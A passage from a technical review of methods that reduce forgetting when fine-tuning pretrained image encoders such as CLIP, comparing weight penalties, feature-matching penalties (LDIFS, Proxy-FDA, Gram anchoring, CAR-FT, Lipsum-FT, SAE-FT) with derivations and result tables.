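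Asadollahzadeh and colleagues instead write that L2-SP "affects all directions in the weight space", and they repeat the point in the caption of their diagram. But in their appendix they split the L2-SP solution into two terms, and the second is W⁰(I − P), the untouched part, for every λ. L2-SP is unusual in how unevenly it mixes old and new weights along the directions present in the data. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also say that lowering λ in the feature penalty weakens the preservation of directions absent from the data, although λ doesn't appear in that part of their formula.

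The two penalties preserve the weights along directions absent from the training data for different reasons. With L2-SP, the pretrained value is the only minimum, so any optimiser that finds the minimum will restore it. The feature penalty is flat along those directions, so the weights keep their pretrained values only if the optimiser never moves them that way. Gradient descent never does, but Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, can, because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If every gradient points along (1, 0.1), Adam's steps point roughly along (1, 1), which has a component in the absent direction. L2-SP would correct this drift, but a feature penalty on the training images would not, because the drift does not change their features.

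Ordinary weight decay erases whatever the pretrained encoder did with an absent direction u, because replacing W⁰ by zero in the L2-SP solution gives Wu = 0. This may help explain why weight decay increased forgetting in the image-reconstruction experiment.

### Why deep networks need not follow the calculation

By this account, the weight penalty should often be safer, but the calculation covers only one linear layer. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues list the restriction to linearised encoders among their limitations. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers are features that change during training, so the directions the data contain are not fixed. Very different images also pass through many of the same weights, so a change that disturbs the features of animal photographs may also disturb those of house numbers. A penalty on movement of the house-number features would then resist that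 change.

The frozen text encoder also fixes the targets, so the image encoder can fit the task only by changing, and a penalty that limits this change worsens the fit. A trainable head removes this conflict whenever the pretrained features are good enough for the task. In the two-dimensional example from Kumar and colleagues, where every training input had x₂ = 0, the pretrained encoder with a head of 2 was correct for every input, but plain fine-tuning changed both the encoder and the head and gave wrong outputs for inputs with a nonzero x₂.

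With an L2-SP penalty of any positive strength on the encoder, the total loss is zero only when the head equals 2 and the encoder has its original weights. A feature penalty of any positive strength does not constrain the encoder's weight on x₂, but gradient descent never changes that weight, so training that brings the total loss to zero ends at the same model. If either penalty is weak, training first fits the task with a changed encoder and then slowly moves the change into the head. In the L2-SP runs of Mukhoti and colleagues, the weights and features similarly move away from their pretrained values early in training and come part of the way back later, and probe accuracy on other datasets dips and then recovers.

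### Digits in colour

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared the penalties in a small nonlinear model. They pretrained an image transformer and a text transformer to match handwritten digits from MNIST with captions such as "the digit 7". They then froze the text transformer and fine-tuned the image transformer on coloured digits. Digits from 0 to 4 were red and digits from 5 to 9 were blue, each with 95% probability. A model can do well on this task by using the colour and ignoring the shape.

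Without a penalty, the model reached 98.5% on the new task, but its accuracy on the original digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%. The reported forgetting was 37.9% without a penalty, 13.6% with the weight penalty and 1.8% with a penalty for mismatch with the fixed pretrained model. A moving teacher lowered it to 0.1%. These figures appear to be percentage points, since accuracy without a penalty fell by 37.8 points, or 39% of its original value. All the penalised models also learned the new task.

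The difference is large and favours matching the pretrained model's behaviour, but it does not confirm the linear theory as directly as Asadollahzadeh and colleagues suggest. In the closed forms, which penalty leads to less forgetting depends on the two penalty strengths and on the variances, and a stronger weight penalty would presumably have reduced forgetting below 13.6 points. The test also favours a feature penalty because the coloured digits have the same range of shapes as the original ones, so the fine-tuning images vary a lot in the respects that matter for the old task.

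### Results on CLIP

Mukhoti and colleagues also test much harder cases, in which the later datasets look nothing like the fine-tuning images. The table compares LP-FT, which has no penalty, with L2-SP and LDIFS. All three start from a head trained on the frozen features. ΔLP is the average change in probe accuracy on the other datasets, as before.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Task accuracy, LP-FT | Task accuracy, L2-SP | Task accuracy, LDIFS | ΔLP, LP-FT | ΔLP, L2-SP | ΔLP, LDIFS |
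|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 84.95 | 83.87 | 85.26 | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.71 | 97.66 | 97.24 | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.41 | 86.94 | 88.99 | −0.11 | +1.03 | +0.86 |
| DTD | 72.18 | 74.63 | 75.27 | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| EuroSAT | 98.87 | 98.20 | 98.22 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| GTSRB | 98.53 | 95.00 | 97.81 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| MNIST | 99.68 | 99.18 | 99.52 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
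| RESISC45 | 95.56 | 94.13 | 95.13 | −2.27 | +0.66 | +0.90 |
| SVHN | 97.50 | 96.54 | 96.95 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| ImageNet | 82.12 | 80.78 | 82.21 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

Either penalty removes most of the forgetting. Averaged over the ten rows, ΔLP is −2.59 for LP-FT, +0.29 for L2-SP and +0.86 for LDIFS. The penalties differ mainly in task accuracy, which averages 90.7% with L2-SP and 91.7% with LDIFS, compared with 91.6% with LP-FT.

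L2-SP's largest loss is on traffic signs (GTSRB), where accuracy falls from 98.53% with LP-FT to 95.00%, more than tripling the number of errors. LDIFS reaches 97.81% there, which is about 50% more errors than LP-FT, and on EuroSAT it makes nearly 60% more. These losses look small in percentage points because LP-FT makes so few errors, but they may matter to someone who fine-tunes a model to read traffic signs.

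The gain on EuroSAT is still large. With LDIFS, probe accuracy rose by 1.06 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.98 on traffic signs, the two datasets where ordinary fine-tuning lost the most. Average zero-shot accuracy on the eight other datasets rose by 2.1 points with LDIFS, but fell by 14.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.8 with L2-SP. The image features therefore stayed aligned with the text encoder, even though LDIFS doesn't use text.

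SVHN was expected to be the hard case for a feature penalty, and LDIFS had its worst average there. But fine-tuning on SVHN with L2-SP led to more forgetting (−2.11 against −0.29) and a lower score on the task, so the linear prediction about which penalty works better fails on this dataset. Measurements after fine-tuning on EuroSAT suggest that this is because keeping a deep network's features stable on one kind of image also keeps them fairly stable on others. Although training used only satellite images, LDIFS also kept the features of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images close to their pretrained values.

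A model can forget some datasets even when its average change is positive. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, LDIFS has a mean ΔLP of +0.86, but probe accuracy fell by 1.97 points on textures and 1.07 on cars. Gains of 4.68 points on house numbers and 4.04 on traffic signs offset these losses in the average. L2-SP's mean of +1.18 after fine-tuning on GTSRB depends even more on one dataset, since accuracy rose by 7.79 points on house numbers but by an average of only 0.23 on the other seven datasets. House numbers have the most room to improve in the benchmark because the pretrained encoder's probe accuracy on them is only 65.47%.

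The choice of starting head matters much more for L2-SP than for LDIFS. When both start from the text vectors instead of a trained head, the average ΔLP over the ten fine-tuning datasets drops to −1.56 for L2-SP but only to +0.53 for LDIFS. On textures, L2-SP from the text vectors causes more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning (−3.71 against −3.01).

The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to L2-SP. Mukhoti and colleagues describe testing seven strengths for LDIFS, from 0.01 to 100, and choosing λ = 10 throughout, but they describe no such search for L2-SP. A weaker weight penalty might have recovered accuracy on traffic signs, and a stronger one might have reduced forgetting after SVHN. A single change of strength seems less likely to fix both forgetting and task accuracy on SVHN, since L2-SP was behind on both. Evidence from language models also counts against constraining the weights.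 In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that L2 penalties and other methods that constrain the weights left accuracy on previously known facts between 0.78 and 0.84, while matching the model's earlier outputs kept it at 0.91.

Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values can reduce forgetting further, even with a feature penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues also applied WiSE-FT, which averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights after training, and chose the mixing proportion on validation images from the task. After fine-tuning on SVHN, averaging raised the mean ΔLP on five other datasets from −10.98 to −7.20 for ordinary fine-tuning, from −2.13 to −0.23 for L2-SP, and from −0.18 to +0.33 for LDIFS. It reduced forgetting for every method but did not change the ranking of these three.

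### Why LDIFS matches several layers

In 2016, Jung and colleagues matched features only at the top hidden layer. Mukhoti and colleagues tested a last-layer version of LDIFS on EuroSAT, and it preserved much less probe accuracy on other datasets than the full version. It also failed to keep the feature distance over all five layers small, so features in the earlier layers had moved even though the penalty constrained the last one.

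Suppose, for example, that a network's first layer computes two features, x₁ and x₂, and its last layer adds them. Every fine-tuning image has x₁ = x₂. The first layer's outputs could then change to 2x₁ and 0 without affecting the sum on any of these images, so a penalty on the last layer's features would be zero. But on a later image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum would be 2 instead of 0. Matching the first layer's features as well would penalise the change to its outputs.

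The same thing can happen inside the first layer, because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable on these images. Matching more layers therefore reduces the model's freedom to change but does not remove it. Mukhoti and colleagues chose their five points to be evenly spaced and to save memory. They do not determine which layers hold which concepts, and the last-layer comparison covers only one fine-tuning dataset.

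### Other encoders

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment on nine encoders. Besides four versions of CLIP, they used FLAVA, another image-text model; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image. ΔLP here is the average over textures, satellite images, traffic signs, aerial scenes and house numbers. All runs again start from a trained head.

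| Encoder | ΔLP, LP-FT | ΔLP, L2-SP | ΔLP, LDIFS | ImageNet accuracy, LP-FT | ImageNet accuracy, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | −3.40 | −1.54 | −0.11 | 78.45 | 78.16 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | −2.17 | −0.88 | +0.10 | 82.12 | 82.21 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | −1.73 | −0.74 | +0.16 | 85.36 | 85.31 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | −1.52 | −0.43 | +0.22 | 87.91 | 87.85 |
| FLAVA ViT-B/16 | −3.04 | −1.10 | +0.04 | 81.36 | 81.61 |
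| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | −1.86 | −0.66 | +0.06 | 85.48 | 86.02 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | −1.40 | −0.19 | +0.13 | 87.90 | 87.91 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | −4.36 | −3.03 | −0.94 | 83.81 | 83.76 |
| MAE ViT-L/16 | −3.59 | −1.82 | −0.12 | 86.04 | 85.90 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, and LDIFS never lowers ImageNet accuracy by more than 0.3 points. Larger transformers forget less than smaller ones of the same family, with or without a penalty.

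The smaller masked autoencoder is the clear exception to the near-zero results. LDIFS reduces its forgetting from 4.36 points to 0.94. This encoder was pretrained on ImageNet itself, so unfamiliar images cannot be the cause. Mukhoti and colleagues do not know whether the masked autoencoders forget more because of their small pretraining set, their training objective or something else. The objective is a plausible cause, because features that help to fill in missing patches need not separate classes well. The encoder may therefore have to change more before a linear head can classify the images, and a penalty that allows this change will also allow some forgetting.

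## Matching neighbourhoods, scores or sparse components instead of whole features

LDIFS penalises any movement of an image's features, including movement that does no harm. Suppose the pretrained features of a poodle, a bulldog and a fire truck are vectors of length one at angles of 0°, 20° and 70°. The cosine similarity is 0.94 between the two dogs, 0.64 between the bulldog and the truck, and 0.34 between the poodle and the truck. Rotating the whole space by 90° leaves all three similarities unchanged, and a head that rotates with the features gives the same answers as before, but each vector moves a squared distance of 2. If only the bulldog's vector moves, and it lands on the fire truck's, no head can tell those two images apart. The mean squared distance over the three images is then only 0.24, so the penalty is about an eighth of that for the harmless rotation.

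Huang and colleagues make this objection to LDIFS in general terms. They argue that holding every point in place is too strong a constraint and ignores how the points relate to one another. But a rotation alone would not show that the constraint does harm. Rotating the features doesn't help a linear head fit the task, so gradient descent is unlikely to rotate them. The objection matters only if fine-tuning needs some other change to the features that preserves their useful structure but that LDIFS prevents.

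### Keeping neighbours together

Huang and colleagues' alternative, feature distribution alignment (FDA), protects the neighbourhoods of the pretrained feature space, meaning which images lie close to which others. Proxy-FDA does the same but adds synthetic features.

Each training batch holds 64 images, four from each of 16 similar classes. To find such classes, Huang and colleagues draw a large pool at random, pick one class as a seed, and keep adding the class with the largest neighbour loss relative to those already chosen. The classes need to be similar because, in a batch of unrelated classes, an image's nearest neighbours would mostly share its label, and the task loss already keeps images with the same label together.

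The frozen pretrained encoder then computes features for the whole batch. For each image, the method lists the K nearest neighbours and records the cosine similarity to every other image. K is always larger than four, so every neighbourhood includes images from at least two classes. One neighbourhood in ImageNet contained white French bulldogs and white miniature poodles. The labels don't mention colour, so ordinary fine-tuning on dog breeds could discard it.

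The lists and similarities carry over to the encoder in training. If xᵢ is its feature vector for image i, and B is the batch size, the loss for that image is

(1/(B − 1)) Σⱼ log(1 + exp(wᵢⱼ(b − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)/τ))),

where j runs over the other images and training adjusts the numbers τ and b. The weight wᵢⱼ is the pretrained similarity if j was a neighbour of i, and minus the pretrained similarity if it wasn't. Raising the cosine therefore lowers the loss for neighbours and increases it for non-neighbours, at least as long as the pretrained similarities are positive. Class labels play no part, and neither does the position of any single vector, so a rotation of the whole space leaves the loss unchanged.

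"Alignment" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the pretrained similarities set how strongly each pair attracts or repels and are not targets. For example, with τ = 1 and b = 0, the loss term for two neighbours with a pretrained similarity of 0.9 falls from 0.368 to 0.341 as their cosine rises from 0.9 to 1. The loss therefore keeps pulling neighbours together after they have regained their original similarity. This sharpens the pretrained neighbourhoods, which may help later probes but could also blur small differences between neighbours that the fine-tuning task doesn't need.

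The similarities still matter as weights. When Huang and colleagues set them all to one and kept only the neighbour lists, performance fell substantially in their few-shot experiments. Drawing the 16 classes at random also lowered performance considerably.

A small or uniform dataset has few neighbourhoods to protect, so Proxy-FDA generates extra synthetic features called "proxies". A small network with 23,600 parameters takes an image's neighbours, mixes their features with an attention layer, and forms weighted averages of the result. It does the same for the non-neighbours. The proxies get their similarities from the same weighted averages. One part of the network's loss keeps the proxies close to the group they came from, and another spreads them out. The proxies raise the effective batch size from 64 to about 90. A batch with 88 real images and no proxies worked less well.

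### What the neighbourhood penalty gains

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on the ten-dataset benchmark from Mukhoti and colleagues, again with CLIP ViT-B/32 and a head trained on the frozen features.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Task accuracy, LDIFS | Task accuracy, Proxy-FDA | ΔLP, LDIFS | ΔLP, FDA | ΔLP, Proxy-FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 85.26 | 84.69 | −0.18 | +1.02 | +1.26 |
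| CIFAR-10 | 97.24 | 97.61 | +1.18 | +1.55 | +1.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.99 | 88.33 | +0.86 | +1.44 | +1.51 |
| DTD | 75.27 | 77.28 | +0.53 | +1.04 | +1.19 |
| EuroSAT | 98.22 | 98.63 | +1.32 | +1.61 | +1.74 |
| GTSRB | 97.81 | 97.79 | +1.27 | +1.58 | +1.69 |
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.49 | +2.64 | +2.76 | +2.81 |
| RESISC45 | 95.13 | 95.63 | +0.90 | +1.18 | +1.43 |
| SVHN | 96.95 | 96.65 | −0.29 | +0.67 | +0.92 |
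| ImageNet | 82.21 | 82.16 | +0.35 | +1.05 | +1.22 |
| Mean | 91.66 | 91.82 | +0.86 | +1.39 | +1.54 |

Ordinary fine-tuning has a mean ΔLP of −4.37, so most of the improvement had already come from LDIFS. Proxy-FDA adds another 0.68 points, 0.53 of them from the neighbourhood penalty without proxies. FDA lengthens training by 7% and Proxy-FDA by 17%. The gain over LDIFS is largest after fine-tuning on cars and house numbers, the two datasets where LDIFS still left some forgetting. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned eight other encoders on ImageNet, and Proxy-FDA's average ΔLP is positive for all eight, including the smaller masked autoencoder, where it is +0.39 compared with −0.94 for LDIFS.

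Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Huang and colleagues chose the penalty strength and K separately for each dataset, while Mukhoti and colleagues used one strength for LDIFS throughout.

The results of a further experiment, in which the model learned house numbers, CIFAR-100 and aerial scenes in turn, appear inconsistent. Mean probe accuracy on six other datasets was afterwards 89.12% with LDIFS and 89.09% with Proxy-FDA, but the reported ΔLP values are −0.23 and +0.96 respectively. ΔLP should subtract the same pretrained accuracy from both, so LDIFS should be 0.03 points higher. Separately trained baseline probes could explain the mismatch. If the main benchmark has the same problem, the difference between LDIFS and Proxy-FDA is less certain than its consistency across ten rows suggests.

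Proxy-FDA helps much more when data are scarce and the starting method does nothing to preserve the pretrained features. CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns vectors that replace the words around a class name. Huang and colleagues trained it on 16 images per class for half of each dataset's classes, then tested it on the other half. Adding Proxy-FDA raised accuracy on the new classes from 63.22% to 73.67%, averaged over 11 datasets, and accuracy on the training classes slightly, from 82.69% to 83.16%. Untuned CLIP gets about 74.2% on the new classes, so the penalty prevented nearly all of the loss but did not improve on the original model. Proxy-FDA helped less with PromptSRC, which already matches features and outputs to those of the pretrained model. Accuracy on new classes rose only from 76.10% to 77.45%.

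### Moving further and forgetting less

During fine-tuning on EuroSAT, Huang and colleagues tracked squared feature distance, OTDD (the optimal-transport distance between whole sets of features) and ΔLP on other datasets. For most methods, models whose features moved further by either distance also forgot more. The exception was that both versions of FDA moved features further than LDIFS did by squared distance, but forgot less and had lower OTDD.

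This is direct evidence against using squared distance as the objective, because LDIFS keeps that distance lower than a competing method does and still performs worse. The evidence for replacing it with OTDD is weaker. The curves cover only one fine-tuning dataset, and FDA protects the same local clusters that OTDD compares, so its low OTDD is partly by design.

The result helps show what kind of movement FDA allows. OTDD did not detect the coordinate swap in the earlier four-image example only because the four points formed a symmetrical pattern. For the poodle, the bulldog and the truck, with each image as its own cluster, the quarter turn gives a squared OTDD of about 3.8. A large rotation of an irregular cloud would therefore raise OTDD. Since OTDD stayed low on EuroSAT, the cloud probably remained roughly where it was while individual images moved around inside it. The freedom to rotate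 the whole space makes the objection to LDIFS easy to state, but it may have had little to do with the improvement.

### Similarities within one image

A penalty can also preserve the exact similarities between features instead of using them as weights. *DINOv3* (2025) does this for the patches of a single image. DINOv3 is a family of image encoders trained without labels, the largest of which has 6.7 billion parameters. A linear classifier on the image-level features improved throughout training. But segmentation, which relies on patch features to assign a class to every pixel, got worse after about 200,000 steps. In the largest model, segmentation performance eventually fell below its early level.

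In similarity maps at 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact region around it. By 600,000 steps, the maps had deteriorated, and many irrelevant patches elsewhere in the image had become similar to it too. Each patch's features had also moved closer to the vector that represents the whole image.

The remedy, *Gram anchoring*, compares tables of similarities. Scale each patch's features to length one and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. Then XXᵀ, the Gram matrix, contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. With X for the model in training and X_G for an earlier checkpoint, the penalty is

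‖XXᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the two tables. If R is a rotation, (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so rotating the features costs nothing. Unlike the FDA loss, this penalty reaches its minimum exactly when the similarities equal the old ones. In the example of the two dogs and the truck, it is zero for the quarter turn and 0.97 when the bulldog lands on the truck.

DINOv3's training applied the penalty only after a million steps, but the penalty still repaired badly degraded patch features. Performance on segmentation and similar tasks improved markedly within 10,000 steps, while most image-level benchmarks changed little. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses the same approach in its final 20,000 training steps, with a frozen checkpoint from before its patch features began to degrade as the reference.

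DINOv3 uses Gram anchoring during continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning on a new task. Gram anchoring compares patches only with other patches of the same image, so each image's features could rotate differently without any penalty. Patches of grass in two different images might then no longer have similar features. DINOv3's other losses presumably prevent this by matching the features of different views of an image, but a fine-tuning task might not.

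*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about separate views of an image. It reports that anchoring to an older DINO model substantially improved the matching of corresponding patches in a mid-sized transformer. In a larger one, anchoring made the appearance of patches easier to read from the deeper layers but did not consistently improve matching.

### Scores against text

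None of these relational penalties preserves the match between image features and text vectors. The coordinate swap in the earlier cat and dog example leaves every similarity between images unchanged but breaks zero-shot classification. Two methods directly penalise changes in how image features relate to text.

*Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that CLIP recognises more than the object in a picture. By comparing an image's features with phrases about style, the pretrained model could tell art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches apart with 82.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on object labels, its accuracy fell to 26.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

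Their method, CAR-FT, turns this ability into a penalty. Take a set of templates such as "a sketch of a [class]" and "a cartoon of a [class]". For each one, average the text vectors over all class names, so that mostly the description of the context is left. Stacking these averages as the columns of a matrix W gives each image a probability for each context:

p(x) = softmax(Wᵀh(x)),

where h(x) is the image's feature vector. With p⁰ for the pretrained encoder's probabilities, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

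Σₘ p⁰ₘ(x) log(p⁰ₘ(x)/pₘ(x)),

which is zero when the two encoders agree on every context. The fine-tuned model then recognised the four styles with 83.5% accuracy, a point better than the original, and it also did better on shifted versions of ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the penalty in CAR-FT constrains at most 79 of the 512 directions in the feature space for each image, because CAR-FT uses 80 templates and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. If fine-tuning merged the features of a photographed cat with those of a photographed dog, the context probabilities might not change. The task loss would prevent this merging only if cats and dogs were among its classes.

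The method also depends on how well the pretrained model recognises contexts. Mao and colleagues found gains of only 0.2 to 0.3 points under distribution shift with two CLIP variants pretrained on just 15 million images. The method needs a text encoder, so it can't work on an encoder pretrained on images alone.

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, replace the chosen descriptions with random text. They first tested the feature-distortion theory of Kumar and colleagues on CLIP transformers. With DomainNet, the features of shifted images moved further than those of in-distribution images, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Changes in image-text scores showed a clearer pattern. They measured the squared change in the score between an image and a random string during fine-tuning, averaged over many images and strings. Methods with smaller changes generally kept more of their accuracy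 under shift, even though most were not designed to preserve these scores.

Lipsum-FT penalises the change directly. At every training step it draws M = 80 nonsense texts of eight tokens each from CLIP's vocabulary. If g(tₘ) is the text vector of the m-th one, the penalty is

(1/2M) Σₘ (g(tₘ)·h(x) − g(tₘ)·h⁰(x))².

The strings do not have to describe anything, because they serve as directions for comparing the two image encoders. Using new strings at every step covers far more of the space than a fixed list could.

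Some algebra shows how close this is to a feature penalty. Write δ = h(x) − h⁰(x) for the movement of the image's features. Averaged over all random texts, the penalty becomes

½ δᵀCδ, where C is the average of g(t)g(t)ᵀ.

If text vectors covered all directions equally, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and Lipsum-FT would be an ordinary squared penalty on the final features. Real text vectors probably don't, so the penalty is stricter along directions in which texts have large components and looser along the rest, where movement barely changes the scores with almost all texts. The coordinate swap is still penalised, by 0.5 per image when the two texts are "cat" and "dog".

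The loss and the text both matter. CAR-FT's divergence doesn't change when all of an image's scores rise by the same amount, but a squared error does. On DomainNet's infographics, Nam and colleagues raised CAR-FT's accuracy from 43.3% to 44.5% by switching to squared error alone, and to 45.8% by switching to random text alone. Both changes together gave 46.0%, so random text accounts for most of the improvement. Texts of eight tokens worked better than texts of one or 32, which suggests that some directions are more useful than others, even when the words are meaningless.

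### Sparse components

Another way to loosen LDIFS is to split each feature vector into parts and restrict which parts can appear. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. CLIP ViT-B/16's feature vectors have 512 numbers each. The autoencoder's dictionary has 2,048 directions, and it uses 16 of them for each image. Many of these directions, or components, correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a ladder or red paint.

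The autoencoder trains on the pretrained encoder's features and then stays fixed. Let r be an image's feature vector, s the 2,048 component strengths (all but 16 of them zero), and D the matrix of directions, so that Ds approximates r. A superscript 0 marks the pretrained encoder's values. The method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the task loss, each with its own strength:

- a residual penalty, ‖(r − r⁰) − D(s − s⁰)‖²;
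- an addition penalty, the sum of |sₖ| over all components k with s⁰ₖ = 0, divided by 2,048.

The residual penalty discourages changes to the part of each vector that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct, which accounts for about 22% of the variance in the pretrained features. Rearranging the penalty's expression gives (r − Ds) − (r⁰ − Ds⁰), the change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Morelli and colleagues explain the penalty as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, but 2,048 directions in a 512-dimensional space will normally span all of it, so that restriction alone would not rule out any change.

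The addition penalty applies to the explained part. It penalises activating a new component, but not strengthening or weakening one that was already active in the image. Because the autoencoder always uses 16 components, an image that gains none also loses none. Suppose a fire truck's ladder component rises from 3 to 5 and its red-paint component falls from 2 to 1. If the reconstruction error stays the same, both penalties are zero, but the squared feature distance is 5 if the two components' directions are perpendicular and have length one.

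Morelli and colleagues chose this rule because they expect CLIP to represent the relevant concepts already, so that a new task mainly requires reweighting them. For example, the pretrained model classified a pirate ship in one ImageNet image as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the schooner and pirate ship components were both still active, but the pirate ship component had become the stronger of the two, and the model classified the image correctly.

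The table compares SAE-FT with a plain squared penalty on the final features and with WiSE-FT's weight averaging. "Components kept" is the average share of an image's active components that are the same as before fine-tuning. The last column is the average over four shifted test sets.

| Model | CKA with pretrained | Components kept | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
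| Pretrained, zero-shot | 1.00 | 100% | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 43% | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Squared penalty | 1.00 | 67% | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 78% | 82.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT keeps more components than the squared penalty, but Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that this barely improves accuracy. WiSE-FT replaces more than half of the components and is nearly as accurate under shift. A penalty built on 16 principal components, which are unlikely to match human concepts, also reached 64.5%. Most of the benefit here seems to come from limiting how far the features move overall, whatever basis the penalty uses.

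Morelli and colleagues also tested the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10, all collections of everyday objects, using CLIP's text vectors as the head. Average accuracy was 86.7% before fine-tuning, 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 87.8% with either SAE-FT or the squared penalty.

SAE-FT has a clearer advantage on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras that pretrained CLIP classifies very poorly. On pictures from new cameras, SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the squared penalty scored 34.7, on a measure that weights every species equally. SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 points between runs, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The result is consistent with the idea that being free to reweight components helps when the pretrained features need a lot of adapting. On a set of satellite images with a similar shift, the two penalties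 tied.

Storing the features and training the autoencoder adds little computation. On ImageNet it took about 70 minutes, while each of the ten epochs of fine-tuning took nearly two hours. Accuracy can depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they need to be chosen carefully. With 32 active components instead of 16, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, although Morelli and colleagues did not readjust the penalty strengths for that test. The more lasting benefit may be diagnostic, since the fixed dictionary lets a person see which concepts gained or lost weight.

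The strong result for the plain squared penalty is surprising because Mukhoti and colleagues found that matching only the last layer protected performance on other datasets much less than matching five layers. But they fine-tuned on satellite images, whereas Morelli and colleagues used ImageNet. A penalty on a thousand classes of varied photographs restricts the encoder in many more ways than the same penalty on ten kinds of land use. Morelli and colleagues' test sets also looked more like their training images.

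Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, centre their objection to all these penalties on the dependence on inputs. They argue that distances between weights, features or scores are imperfect substitutes for the distance between two models as functions, which is the average squared difference between their outputs over the images of interest. To test this, they moved pretrained CLIP models by equal amounts along ten random directions, computed separately for each kind of distance. Only the directions computed from output distance consistently preserved accuracy on shifted images. Random movements are weak evidence about the path that fine-tuning takes. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because the images of interest are the ones the model will be used on later, and the person fine-tuning it usually has only the training set.

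## Choosing the inputs on which the two models are compared

A feature or output penalty compares the fine-tuned model with its teacher only on particular images, so the training loss does not change if the two models begin to differ on others. Most people compute the penalty on the fine-tuning images. They could also use edited copies of those images, images altered to cause errors, or a separate set of real or synthetic photographs.

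The linear model from the comparison of weight and feature penalties shows how much this choice can matter. There, the feature penalty used the fine-tuning images X. Suppose it uses other images Z instead, so that it equals (λ/2)‖WZ − W⁰Z‖². Take a direction u that is an eigenvector of both XXᵀ and ZZᵀ, and let the fine-tuning images have variance s along it and the other images variance r. Setting the gradient to zero gives

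Wu = [λr/(s + λr)]W⁰u + [s/(s + λr)]W*u.

This gives the earlier result for the feature penalty when r = s, and the result for the weight penalty when r = 1 in every direction. So in a linear model, L2-SP has the same effect as a feature penalty on inputs that vary equally in all directions.

In the earlier example with exchanged variances, the later images' features moved by 6.46 with the feature penalty and 0.56 with the weight penalty, at an extra squared task error of 0.25. If a feature penalty with λ = 1 is instead computed on images that vary like the later ones, the features move by only 0.24 and the extra error is also 0.24, but in practice the later images are usually unknown.

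### The fine-tuning images alone

When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a model on EuroSAT, applying the LDIFS penalty to satellite images also protected the features of everyday photographs and traffic signs. They conclude that preserving the pretrained model's behaviour doesn't require third-party datasets, and that samples from the fine-tuning set "can be sufficient". A likely reason is that satellite images and everyday photographs share edges, colours and textures, which the early layers process with the same weights. LDIFS compares features at five depths, so it directly limits how much those shared layers change.

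These distance measurements cover one fine-tuning dataset and three others. The probe results cover more pairs and show uneven protection. With LDIFS, fine-tuning on EuroSAT raised probe accuracy on house numbers by 3.03 points, but fine-tuning on house numbers lowered it on EuroSAT by 0.78 points. The pretrained probe had little room to improve on EuroSAT, which explains part of the asymmetry but not the drop. Still, the penalty during fine-tuning on house numbers removed nearly all of the average loss of accuracy on other datasets, which is more than I would have expected from such uniform images. Li and Hoiem's output matching on handwritten digits did less well, but it compared only the final predictions of a much older network.

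Practitioners can check with little compute whether the protection spreads beyond the fine-tuning images by measuring the feature distance during training on a few thousand unlabelled photographs unrelated to the task. If the distance grows on these photographs but stays small on the fine-tuning images, the protection isn't spreading. This check gives an early warning but can't replace ΔLP, because feature distance can miss a small but destructive change, as the earlier examples showed.

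### Altered copies of the fine-tuning images

Yuan and colleagues try to imitate later images by editing the ones they have. Their method, FRR-FT, uses RandAugment, a standard tool that applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes. Write x̃ for the altered copy of an image x, f for the outputs of the model in training and f⁰ for those of the pretrained model. FRR-FT adds two terms to the task loss, each with its own strength:

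- a match with the pretrained model, (1/N) Σᵢ |f(x̃ᵢ) − f⁰(x̃ᵢ)|²;
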